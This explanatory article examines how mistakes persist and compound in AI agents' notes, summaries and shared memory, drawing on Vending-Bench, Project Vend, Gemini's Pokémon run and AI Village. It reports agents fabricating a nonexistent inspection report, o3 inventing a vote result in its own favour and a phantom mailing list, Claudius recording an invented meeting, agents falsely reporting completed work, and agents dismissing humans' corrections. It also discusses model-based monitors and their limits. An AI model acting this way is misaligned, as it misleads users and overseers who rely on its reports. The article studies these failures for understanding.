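# How errors persist and compound in AI agents' own notes and summaries

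## How an agent's records are written, read and shortened

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and carrying out the actions the model requests. Some agents now work for hours or weeks and accumulate far more text than a model can read at once, so the agent, or the software that runs it, writes shorter records of what has happened and works from those. A mistake in such a record can last a long time. The model may read it back as fact, act on it and write it down again, and the earlier note then appears to support the new one. Some of these mistakes are lost details and others are unchecked statements, and it is an open question which kind does more harm.

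### The loop and the context window

Most popular agents run the same loop, which *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as an example. The agent sends the model its standing instructions, a list of tools, the user's request and a record of everything that has happened since. The model replies with text and sometimes a request to use a tool. If there is a request, the agent runs the tool, adds the output to the record and sends everything to the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request.

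In the worked example, a user asks Codex to fix a type error in a file called main.py. The model reads the file, patches line 42 and runs the tests, which print so much output that Codex has to shorten the history. If the shortened version omits the test failures, the agent may never fix the bug, and if it omits the agent's decision about the fix, the agent may forget that it made one.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at one step, called its context window. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Quality declines well before the window is full, which Anthropic describes as "a performance gradient rather than a hard cliff". *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracy losses of 14 to 85 percent on long inputs that still held all the relevant information. Agents therefore shorten their records often, and before the window is full.

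Agents could, in principle, go back to the raw log (the unedited record of actions and of what the environment returned) and summarise it afresh for every question. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that for an 800,000-token session on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a new 100,000-token summary would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes per question. Most agents therefore leave the raw log in storage and send the model only the shortened version. As a result, the model can work from a summary that contradicts a correct fact in the stored log.

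Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, write the memory step of the loop as a formula:

$m_{t+1} = L_M(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$

The memory after a step, $m_{t+1}$, depends on the memory before it, the action $a_t$ and the new observation $o_{t+1}$. An error in the old memory can therefore enter the new one directly, when the agent copies it, or indirectly, when the error influences the action and the action produces observations that fit it.

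### Five kinds of record

A scratchpad holds free-form notes that the agent writes for itself during a task. The events a note describes are at first still in the context window, and the note becomes a substitute for them once the software shortens the history. This happens in Inspect, agent software made by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, Inspect warns the model when the window is nearly full so that it can save decisions, discoveries, file paths and next steps to files. Inspect then shortens the history and clears the text that the agent has just saved from that history. The complete history is still stored, but the model no longer receives it.

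Every session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins with an empty context window. Anthropic describes two kinds of memory file that carry knowledge between sessions: instructions that the user writes, and notes that Claude writes from the user's corrections and preferences. A new session has these files in place of the earlier conversations, even if a transcript survives. Anthropic says that only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of Claude's notes load at the start, so the model begins without any useful information further down.

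Compaction replaces older conversation with a shorter version when the context window fills. Usually the model writes a summary and the software decides when. Cruder methods only delete text. Inspect, for example, can drop the oldest messages, or remove the results of old tool calls while keeping the calls themselves. In a formal analysis of compaction, Tirmazi and colleagues separate methods that select pieces of the history from methods that generate new text. Selection can lose a fact or its context, but only generated text, such as a summary, can introduce a sentence that was never in the history.

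Systems differ in what they do with the raw log after compaction. Codex and Inspect store it where the model can't see it. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's notes on a company's in-house system, describes software that compacts at 80 percent of the context window and then gives the agent the old context as a file it can open and search. On OpenAI's developer platform, the compacted item itself is encrypted and "not intended to be human-interpretable", so developers can't read it to check for mistakes.

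In a memory store, the agent or its software saves many separate records outside the context window, and a search fetches those that seem relevant to the current step. If the store holds pieces of the log itself, nothing disappears from storage, but the search can still miss a fact the agent needs, leaving the agent without it for that step. Chen and colleagues describe this search as brittle when fragments are noisy or resemble one another.

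Consolidation turns many experiences or remarks into fewer general facts or lessons. The model writes these after a user corrects it or at the end of a stretch of work, and they often end up in a memory file. Anthropic lists "learnings and patterns", such as debugging insights, among the contents of Claude's notes. A lesson replaces the episodes it came from. If an agent sees two late parcels and writes that a courier is unreliable, a later reader can't tell from that sentence that it is based on two parcels. The reader would have to check the log, which may still hold the episodes.

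### One compaction from start to finish

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a form of summarization that runs on the company's servers. When a conversation passes a set number of tokens (150,000 by default, with a minimum of 50,000), the software prompts the model to write a summary that will let it continue the task. The default prompt requests "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." and states that the summary will replace the raw history. It does not instruct the model to separate what it observed from what it assumed. Developers can supply their own prompt, which replaces the default entirely.

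The software then drops every message that came before the summary. Some setups keep the most recent turns word for word, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends when the last few turns must reach the model intact. The model then continues with the summary in place of the dropped messages.

When the window fills again, Codex, Claude Code and most of their rivals summarise the old summary together with the text that follows it, so each compaction builds on the one before. Codex displays a warning that several compactions in one thread can make the model less accurate. Inspect instead detects the existing summary and summarises only what came after it. This avoids rewriting the old summary, but presumably also preserves any errors in it.

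*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025) prints both summaries from a small demonstration in which a customer-service agent works through five support tickets, with the trigger for summarizing set very low, at 5,000 tokens. The first summary, written after two tickets, includes the tracking number that one customer had reported as invalid and records that another customer had received a Yellow Widget Lite instead of a Green Device Max. In the second summary, written eight turns later, these details have been shortened to "tracking number reported invalid" and "wrong item received", without the number or either product name.

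This caused no harm, since those tickets were closed. At the end of the run, the agent told the user that all five tickets had a draft response and were complete. Its only record of the first four was the second summary, because the tool results that showed the work were no longer in its input. Nothing suggests that the report was wrong, but if the summary had wrongly listed a ticket as complete, nothing in the model's input would have shown the error.

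### Omissions, false records and outdated records

An omission is an error in which a record leaves out something true and needed. A false record states something untrue as fact. An outdated record was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is, such as a note that says the tests pass, written before a colleague changed the code and made them fail.

Chen and colleagues show the first two in traces from real agents. One agent was looking for a first name shared by two people whose mothers also shared a first name. It had partly verified the right answer, "Tom", and had two other candidates left to check. The summary kept only the other two, and the agent never returned to Tom. A coding agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code by following it.

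None of this triggered a warning. After a compaction, every step the agent takes follows from the summary, so its behaviour looks coherent and the damage becomes apparent only when the task fails.

The three errors also call for different checks. Comparing a record with the raw log can expose a false record but not an outdated one, which still matches the log. Only checking the current state of the world will catch an outdated record. Omissions are hard to judge because every summary leaves things out by design, and whether a missing detail mattered depends on what the agent needs later.

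### An invented example: the delivery date

In this invented example, an agent does the purchasing for a bakery. On Monday the flour supplier writes that the order "will go out this week". The last two orders arrived on a Thursday, so the agent assumes this one will too and writes in its memory file, "Flour: delivery confirmed for Thursday."

On Tuesday a new session starts with an empty context window. The agent reads the memory file, which does not include the supplier's message, and orders 60 kilograms of butter to arrive on the same day as the flour. The dairy accepts the order. The agent adds a second note: "Butter ordered for Thursday to match the confirmed flour delivery."

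On Wednesday the owner asks whether baking can start on Friday. The agent now has two notes and a genuine acknowledgement from the dairy, all with Thursday as the delivery date, and it answers yes. All three are based on Monday's guess. The flour leaves the mill on Friday and arrives the following Tuesday. By then the butter has been taking up space in the cold room for five days.

There were several chances to stop this:

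1. On Monday, as the agent wrote the note, the supplier's message was still in the context window, and a comparison would have cost almost nothing.
2. An honest wording, such as "probably Thursday, going by the last two orders", would have recorded the date's provenance, meaning where a statement came from and how it was established. Tuesday's session would then have known that it had a guess in hand.
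3. On Tuesday, before spending money, the agent could have searched the raw log or asked the supplier. Checking a record against the present state of the world, and correcting it, is called reconciliation.
4. The second note could have said that the date came from Monday's note and that nobody had rechecked it.
5. On Wednesday the agent could have traced both notes to their origin and counted them as one source.

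Checks get harder after the first one. If a compaction on Wednesday had merged the two notes into one line, "flour and butter arrive Thursday (confirmed)", the model's input would no longer have shown even that the claim dated back to Monday.

### Lost details against unchecked statements

If Monday's note had instead left out the flour, the agent might have noticed on Tuesday that it had no date for it and emailed the supplier to ask. A false date would not have prompted it to ask, which is the main reason to suspect that unchecked statements are a worse problem than omissions. But some omissions also go unnoticed. If the missing line had been the owner's instruction never to order perishables without asking her, the agent would have seen no gap and would have ordered the butter.

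The counts so far suggest that omissions cause more failures than false content does. Chen and colleagues attribute roughly 90 percent of the compaction failures in their workloads to omission alone, and the rest to false content or a mixture of the two. But they tested only two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B, on coding and web-search tasks. An error in those tests could affect only one task, while a false line in a memory file can affect many sessions. A count of failures also doesn't measure how bad each one was.

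The categories also overlap. In another of their traces, an agent had established that an 18-inch-tall sideshow performer was Tom Thumb, but the summary named Jeffrey Hudson instead, and the agent then pursued the wrong man. This case fits both categories because the summary omitted the true name and included a false one. The bakery note can likewise be described as recording a falsehood or as leaving out the word "probably". To compare the two kinds of harm fairly, an experimenter would have to make two copies of one record, delete a needed line from one and falsify the same line in the other, and then run the same task from both.

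## Memory designs in long field runs

Several companies and research groups have let agents work for days or months and published accounts of what went wrong, often with extracts from the agents' notes. These accounts show how mistakes entered the notes during ordinary work, how long agents kept acting on them, and what, if anything, made them stop. None of the runs compared the effect of deleting a line from the notes with the effect of falsifying one, as a fair comparison would require.

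### Vending-Bench: a sliding window and three places for notes

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. The agent finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. A sub-agent standing in for a human helper does physical jobs such as stocking the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. It stops early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The researchers ran each model five times.

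The software builds on Inspect but writes no summaries. At each step the model receives the last 30,000 tokens of the history, and anything older drops out of its input. To make up for this, the agent has three places to save information:

- a scratchpad;
- a key-value store, which files each entry under a label, as an address book files a number under a name;
- a vector database, where a search finds entries whose meaning is close to that of the query.

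None of them has a set size limit. The software never rewrites an old entry, so an entry can't degrade through repeated summarising. But the agent has to save a fact before it leaves its context window, and later think to look it up.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model with the highest average earnings, wrote a long scratchpad entry every day on what had sold, what was in stock and whether the day had been good or bad, but it never retrieved any of these entries. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may still have helped the model to reason. The one human who played the game, for five hours, used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, which a player needs again.

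The failure Backlund and Petersson saw most often resembles the one at the invented bakery. A supplier confirms an order by email and gives an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes the goods are in storage and tells the sub-agent to stock the machine. If the delivery comes later in the day, the sub-agent finds nothing and reports an error. The agent could solve the problem by waiting for the email that announces the delivery or by checking the inventory again in the evening. Instead, the agents tended to look for another explanation for the error and act on it.

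In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent concluded that the system had failed. It also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the game, and it sent notices that it was closing the business. The simulation had no way to close the business, so the daily fee continued. The agent mistook the fee for theft and reported it to the FBI. When the software prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and gave the date of closure. It never sold an item and had $476 of its $500 left.

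Other models made the same initial mistake but then failed in different ways. An o3-mini agent tried to find someone who could resolve the supposed delivery problem, then began typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. A Gemini 1.5 Pro agent wrote that it had only a few dollars left when it still had about half its money. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and decided that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It sent the supplier legal threats every day, and in one of its last letters, it claimed 77 days of fees as damages.

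One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent eventually recovered from its false belief that the business had failed. It declared the failure at message 245 and spent hundreds of messages producing complaints and stories. Around message 1,081, it reread a shipping email and noticed that the date was later than its failed attempt to stock the machine. It asked the sub-agent to try again and made some sales. The false belief had lasted more than 800 messages, and the email that corrected it had been in the inbox for part of that time.

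The false statements were in the agents' own recent messages, which the software fed back to them as part of the history. Backlund and Petersson don't trace any of these failures to an entry in the three stores. An agent that repeats a claim in every message keeps it inside a sliding window long after the event behind it has dropped out. That would explain how "the business is dead" could last, although the software may have contributed. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, Petersson said one reason for the loops may be the identical reminder the software sends every time an agent replies without using a tool.

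### Whether failures coincided with a full window

To test whether long inputs caused the breakdowns, Backlund and Petersson compared two dates for each of nine models: the average day the 30,000-token window filled up and the average day sales stopped. The two dates were barely correlated (0.167). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's window filled on day 51, and its sales stopped on day 102. The input stops growing once the window is full, so growing input can't explain a failure 51 days later. For o3-mini, the dates were days 52 and 86. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, 24 days before its window filled.

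That correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro's window took 111 days to fill, nearly twice as long as any other, but its sales stopped on day 25. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even this wouldn't prove that full windows cause failure, because a model that uses fewer messages per simulated day gets through more days in a run, which delays both the day its window fills and the day its sales stop.

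Once the context window fills, it stops growing and the agent starts to lose old messages. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their windows filled. Forgetting could therefore have played a part in some failures, and the suggestion in the paper's abstract that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits" is too strong. Forgetting probably did not cause the delivery mistake, though. Most windows took a month or more to fill and orders arrived within days, so the supplier's email was most likely still in the window when the model misread the date.

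In a separate test, Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with more memory did worse. Those with the smallest window lost their history fastest and had the most reason to take notes, but they used the note-taking tools about as much as the others. The test covered one small model with five runs per setting, and two good runs account for most of the spread in the standard setting's results. The test gives some reason to doubt that agents take more notes when they need them, but it is weak evidence that a small window is better in general.

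The founders' later recollection differs from their paper. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast conversation more than a year later, Backlund said that their main lesson from the first Vending-Bench was almost that very full context windows "crashed the models". Petersson confirmed in the same conversation that the window had slid along at a constant size. The measured dates deserve more weight than the recollection, and they don't show a collapse when the window filled.

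Andon Labs has since replaced the benchmark with Vending-Bench 2, which covers a full simulated year and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, adds complications such as adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries. Backlund told Latent Space that earlier models "crashed out" and that current ones always survive the year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a version with several competing agents. The meltdowns of early 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how often today's models fail in this way.

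However, an agent can finish with a good balance even if its records contain errors, such as a false belief about a supplier. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer vending benchmark, makes the general point that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

### Project Vend: the shopkeeper's notes

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs put an agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad. Backlund told Latent Space that the code for the agent, nicknamed Claudius, came almost directly from Vending-Bench. Anthropic employees replaced the simulated customers. They wrote to Claudius on Slack and often tried to trick it.

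Claudius had tools for keeping notes on things like the shop's balance and expected cash flow. Some of its mistakes look like memory errors. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Anthropic doesn't report how long this lasted or whether the account number was in the notes. If it was, Claudius would have read it as fact each time it checked them. Otherwise, it may have relied on its own earlier messages or made the same kind of error again.

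The discounts are just as hard to interpret. An employee pointed out that a 25 percent discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and said it would drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It may have lost its record of the decision, or it may have had the decision in its notes and given in to the next customer who asked, since Anthropic describes the model as far too willing to please. Anthropic does say that learning and memory were "substantial challenges" in this phase.

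At least one record is certainly false. On the afternoon of March 31, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*, to sign a contract. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it was a language model, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff.

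Claudius then realised that the date was April 1. Its notes recorded a meeting with security at which someone told it that it had been modified, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. The meeting never happened, and nobody had modified Claudius as a joke. It gave the staff this explanation and went back to normal work.

Here the false record came at the end of the trouble and seems to have helped end it. The agent's behaviour would have suggested that the problem was over, but its notes now contained an invented meeting. Anthropic doesn't mention anyone removing the note, and says it doesn't understand what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered.

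### What the operator could see

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers its growing number of real machines. By then Andon Labs had installed seven, run by six different models, and more than 500 people had used them. The agents kept notes, including "private" ones that Andon Labs told them nobody else could read, but it monitored all the notes.

The report describes two kinds of monitoring. Other models read the agents' messages as they came in, a few at a time to save money, and looked for obvious misbehaviour. Andon Labs concedes that with so little context these monitors often can't tell whether an agent is telling the truth. The company also occasionally exported the history in long overlapping pieces and had a reasoning model search it for problems. Keeping the raw log this way helps the company find out later what went wrong, but it doesn't help an agent that is about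 to act on a bad note.

The agents sometimes gave customers false information, for example about the status of special orders. According to Andon Labs, this can happen when the correct information no longer fits in the context window or when the agent doesn't use a tool to check its claim. Looking up the order would prevent both kinds of error. The agent usually apologised and corrected itself when challenged, so these errors lasted until a customer noticed them.

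Some apparent memory slips in the logs were deliberate fabrications. A staff member asked an agent running on the model gpt-oss-20b for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which didn't exist. In its reasoning, the agent noted that it had no such file and considered whether it was allowed to make one up. It then sent a link and a summary with an inspection date, a list of findings and a date for the next visit. Someone who saw only the reply might have thought the agent had mixed up two documents.

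Another problem was the volume of notes. When customers wanted refunds and the staff who handled them were away, an agent acting as chief executive described the delay, in capital letters, as a "nuclear payment" crisis. Andon Labs says the agent also created many practically meaningless notes and tasks in the same style. Such notes can do damage even when they contain nothing false, because they take up space and the agent may later treat its own alarmed wording as evidence of an emergency. Andon Labs observed that this language tends to escalate as models interact with themselves and with one another, and that in extreme cases the agents stop using their tools efficiently.

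### Project Vend: structured business records

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase in which Claudius had better records. Claudius now had customer relationship management software, which tracks customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius could also set itself reminders, check prices online with a browser and collect payment before ordering.

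These tools changed what the agent had to remember. In the first phase, Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research and sold them at a loss. Once the purchase price was always displayed, Claudius no longer had to record it correctly and then remember to look it up. Similarly, an agent with a reminder doesn't have to remember to check for a task due next week.

Anthropic's instructions also required Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a customer who asked for a new product. This was a form of reconciliation done before each promise instead of after a complaint. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waiting times, and both were more realistic. Anthropic counts the required check among the changes that made the most difference and compares it to bureaucracy, with checklists serving as "a kind of institutional memory".

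The shop did much better. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on, and the business expanded to New York and London. It is impossible to say how much of this came from the records, because Anthropic also switched from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the instructions, and kept changing the system throughout. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

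Better software did not stop Claudius from accepting false information from customers. Claudius held a vote on what to call its new chief executive, another agent that would supervise it. One employee claimed that his whole part of the organisation had voted for a certain name, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. Petersson told Latent Space that another participant got 164,000 votes counted by falsely claiming that every Apple employee had backed his suggestion. Claudius then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one and announced that a member of staff had won the job. According to Anthropic, the project's overseers had to take back control, while Petersson remembers that the human resigned the next day.

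Seymour Cash, the agent eventually made chief executive, was supposed to act as a check on Claudius. After its arrival, Claudius gave about 80 percent fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same underlying model and sharing many blind spots. A second reader can catch an error that the first made by chance, but is much less likely to catch one that both are prone to make. The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", one of which listed 27 notes on the journey among the night's achievements. Anthropic stopped this with firmer instructions.

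In the second phase, Andon Labs also split Claudius into parallel branches, because a single agent had struggled to keep up with ten Slack conversations at once. Each branch had the context of its own conversation and a small memory shared with the others. This design keeps one customer's order from crowding out another's, but a branch may lack something that another has just learned.

### Pokémon: a knowledge file and poisoned summaries

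In the vending runs, the agents often had correct information available but didn't look at it. Two public attempts to play old Pokémon games avoided that problem by placing the agent's records directly in the model's input. In Claude Plays Pokémon, which Anthropic began to stream in 2025, the model kept a file of knowledge about the game and could edit it during play. The software included the file in the prompt, so Claude didn't have to remember to open it. The drawback is that wrong entries also reach the model at every step until it changes them.

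Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, also from 2025, gives an example of the harm this can do. An independent developer set up Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon Blue, and the model worked from summaries of earlier play and a list of current goals. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the road, and the player has to bring him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake the guard wants tea, an item that doesn't exist in the original. Gemini came to treat the tea as necessary and, in the report's words, spent "many, many hours" trying to find it or hand it over.

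Google calls the severe form of this problem context poisoning. False statements about the state of the game enter several parts of the model's input, such as the goals and the summary, and can take a very long time to undo. The model then pursues impossible or irrelevant goals. Like the bakery's two notes, the copies appear to confirm one another. If the summary records that the guard wants tea and the goal list includes finding tea, correcting one leaves the other in place, and the next summary may well restore the error.

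The tea came from the model's training, where the two versions of the game are easily mixed up. It would have counted as an unsupported entry, a statement in a summary that neither the environment's output nor the previous summary establishes. Comparing it with the log would have shown that nobody in the game had asked for tea. For the second run, the developer instead told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. That run avoided several such mistakes. Google adds that the instruction may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge.

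### AI Village: a memory that the agent edits

AI Village is a long-running project in which agents from several companies, each with its own computer, pursue open-ended goals and talk in a group chat. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) includes a May 2026 message in which the organisers described the memory design to the agents. An agent takes up to about 40 actions in a session. The software then prompts it to consolidate, which means adding to its memory and starting a new session. If the memory exceeds the maximum length, which is uncommon, the agent has to rewrite it more briefly.

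A memory entry usually survives word for word from one session to the next, and the main risk comes when an agent occasionally rewrites it. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes the kind of error she believes arises during these rewrites. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 got stuck when asked to open a Twitter account, and proposed an invented name and password as placeholders. Another time, it made up a person called Alex Doe for a personal website it had to build. Such details do no harm while the memory describes them as made up, but if the agent shortens "placeholder name, not real" to the name alone, it can't tell in later sessions that the name is fake. The organisers checked how often agents invented data and then forgot that it was fake, and found that o3 did this a lot and none of the others did it regularly. Tekofsky gives no counts, so the mechanism is plausible but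 not measured.

Like the bakery's note without its "probably", such an entry is an omission and a false record at once.

A correct memory entry doesn't always prevent errors, even when it is in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.1 had written to a charity about a tool it had built and received a clear refusal. Its memory contained the refusal alongside another agent's claim that the charity's response amounted to "social proof". The software included this memory in every prompt, but Opus 4.1 still wrote emails saying that the charity had validated the tool and was introducing it worldwide. Tekofsky found no sign in the agent's reasoning that it meant to deceive. Nothing had gone missing from the memory, so saving more would not have prevented this. The organisers eventually told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails, which ended the emails but didn't resolve the contradiction.

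Some false claims ended when somebody checked the source. When people in the chat asked for the result of a public vote on whether o3 should remain in charge of a project, o3 made up a result in its own favour. Claude Sonnet 3.7 checked the votes and found that 9 of 13 were against o3 remaining in charge. In another case, Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent emails and set up web pages for its online shop, but a follower of the project wrote in to say that none of this had happened.

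### What the agents built to improve their memory

On May 25, 2026, the organisers gave the Village's agents a day to improve their own memory. The agents couldn't change the software, but they could set up files outside it, which the organisers warned they "would have to then remember to use". Most of what is known about the day comes from AI Digest's summary, which was written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The agents' messages quoted in the summary are better evidence than its narrative.

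Many agents settled on a very short internal memory that points to a larger collection of files elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.5 cut its memory from about 7,000 words to 500, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from about 18,000 to 823. A short memory leaves more room in the context window and less text for a forced rewrite to damage. But the agent no longer sees most of its notes unless it opens the right file. The same weakness made Claude 3.5 Sonnet's daily entries in Vending-Bench useless as a memory.

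To deal with this, the agents wrote indexes. Several adopted a common format for listing what their files contained, and Claude Opus 4.6 built a scanner that found at least 118 listed items in ten collections. Claude Opus 4.7 listed 23 items and wrote a self-test to check whether it could retrieve them. According to the summary, the test caught actual defects. This is the one clear report of a new tool finding errors that day, and the errors were in retrieval. An agent could pass this kind of test by finding its note that flour will be delivered on Thursday, even if the note has the wrong day.

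Opus 4.7 also worked out why its memory had failed during the previous project. It had a rule to check recent events for its own messages before sending feedback, but it still sent the same feedback twice. "Rules in memory don't run themselves," it wrote, and it decided to turn such rules into steps at fixed points in its work. GPT-5.5 went further and wrote a script to prevent duplicates, which blocks a chat message until the agent has filled in a four-part note about it. Project Vend's compulsory price checks relied on the same idea, but here the agents imposed the procedure on themselves and would have to keep using it. DeepSeek-V3.2 set up a system to prevent confusion about dates three days after making such mistakes. It isn't clear from the summary whether the system caught any.

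The agents had conflicting evidence on whether the software imposed a minimum length on memories, and they settled the question by experiment. The minimum was supposed to be 7,500 characters, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had saved a memory of 6,486 without trouble. When Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cut its memory from about 13,500 characters to 4,000, the software rejected the attempt with a message that stated the minimum. The minimum applied only when a memory had grown too long and the agent had to rewrite it. Both observations were correct, but a note that stated either as a general rule would have been false.

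Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that a "Filesystem Write Revocation attack" had left it completely unable to make progress. According to the summary, an ordinary disk problem was far more likely. An agent can name this kind of explanation and carry it forward in its notes, and none of the day's indexes or self-tests would have flagged it, because none of them checked whether an agent's beliefs about the world were true.

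The exercise lasted one day, and the organisers didn't compare the agents' error rates before and after it. According to the summary, the agents also spent a great deal of effort building the new systems rather than using them for work. The exercise therefore provides evidence that the agents could diagnose some of their memory problems, but very little evidence on whether their solutions reduced mistakes.

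### The designs compared

Most false beliefs that ended did so after the agent met evidence from outside its own account of events: a date on an email, the real votes, a customer's complaint or a member of staff. Claudius's invented meeting is the odd exception. How long a false belief lasted varied with how soon such evidence appeared and whether the agent paid attention to it, and no memory design guaranteed either.

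These runs can't show which design is safest. Vending-Bench had five runs per model, and most of the other incidents happened once. The models changed between projects and sometimes during one, so a newer design usually came with a more capable model. There was no control group, such as a second Claudius with the same customers and the old notes. The operators published the incidents they noticed, and a strange episode with a blue blazer is easier to notice than a wrong figure that costs a few dollars, so the table compares documented cases rather than error rates.

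| Design | Who writes | Is the raw log kept? | Outside check | Documented error | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench: sliding window with three optional stores | The agent | By the researchers; the model receives only the latest part | Stock and balance tools, if the agent uses them | Treating an order as delivered on the morning it was due | Usually with the failure of the run; one agent recovered after noticing an email's date |
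| Project Vend, first phase: free-form notes | The agent | By the operator | Staff and customers | A note of a security meeting that never took place | The agent resumed normal work; no reported correction of the note |
| Project Vend, second phase: notes with structured business records | The agent and the shop's software | By the operator | Compulsory lookups, staff, and a supervising agent on the same model | Accepting invented votes and naming a staff member chief executive | A human gave up or lost the post |
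| Gemini's Pokémon run: summaries and a goal list | The model | As a public video stream | The game's responses | A search for an item from a different version of the game | After many hours; the second run had new instructions |
| AI Village: a memory included in every prompt | The agent, by adding to it and occasionally rewriting it | Operators can review messages and reasoning | Staff, other agents and the public | A refusal and a supposed endorsement side by side in one memory | Staff told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails |
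| AI Village after the memory exercise: a short memory with outside files | The agent | As above | Self-tests of retrieval | Defects in retrieving saved items | The self-test found them; no measured effect on later work |

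## Mistaken beliefs in documents that several agents share

Agents that work in groups leave information for one another in group chats, shared files and shared memory stores. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, for example, describes agents writing onboarding guides for future members of the Village. An agent that reads these documents can copy any statement into its own memory file, so one agent's mistake can end up in other agents' records.

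### How sharing changes the problem

Suppose the purchasing agent at the invented bakery had kept its note, "Flour: delivery confirmed for Thursday", in a file that two other agents could read. The agent that plans the baking builds its schedule around Thursday, and the agent that deals with customers promises a café bread for Friday. Neither has seen the supplier's message, which gave no date, so neither can tell that Thursday is a guess.

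The date is now in three documents, which appear to confirm one another as the agent's own two notes did in the original example. If the purchasing agent later corrects its note, the schedule and the promise to the café stay wrong until someone corrects them too.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory, describes the same difficulty with retractions. When someone withdraws a contribution, the deletion has to reach every copy derived from it, in every agent that read it. Studies of shared memory rarely test whether this happens.

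Software that tidies a shared store may also interfere with corrections. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory service that removed duplicates immediately and looked for contradictions later, and found that removing duplicates could pre-empt the check for contradictions. A correction often repeats most of the sentence it corrects, so the software could presumably discard it as a duplicate.

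### The contact list

In June 2025, the agents in AI Village were trying to get 100 people to attend a reading of a story they had written. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes how o3 claimed, for no apparent reason, to have a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", so the group now had a file whose name appeared to confirm o3's claim.

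All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the contents. Several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed, but they kept searching. Claude Opus 4 then tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and produced one made up of the other agents and the Village's help desk. Sonnet's version included three venues the agents had contacted, and o3 eventually added some local media outlets. The agents accepted that there had never been a list only after these attempts. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4* quotes the organisers, who estimated that the search wasted more than eight hours and blamed "sycophantic agreement".

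AI Village suggests this happened both because o3 made things up more than the other agents did and because the others tended to take statements at face value and write them into memory. Each agent could then find the list mentioned in its own records.

Kozobarich describes what may be the same incident in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, although she says the search lasted one day. In her account, the agents regarded the humans' correction as gaslighting. Their logs proved only that they had searched. Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote in a history of the Village that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". If this is the same incident, the history leaves out that the humans were right and that the agents eventually accepted it. A newcomer who relied on the history would learn to distrust the people best placed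 to correct the group.

### The charity's refusal

As described earlier, Claude Opus 4.1's memory contained a charity's refusal next to Claude Sonnet 4.5's claim that the reply was "social proof". According to Tekofsky, both agents had written to the charity, Heifer International, about a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and each had received a refusal from a different representative. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that the charity had read and reviewed the tool, and told the group that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it.

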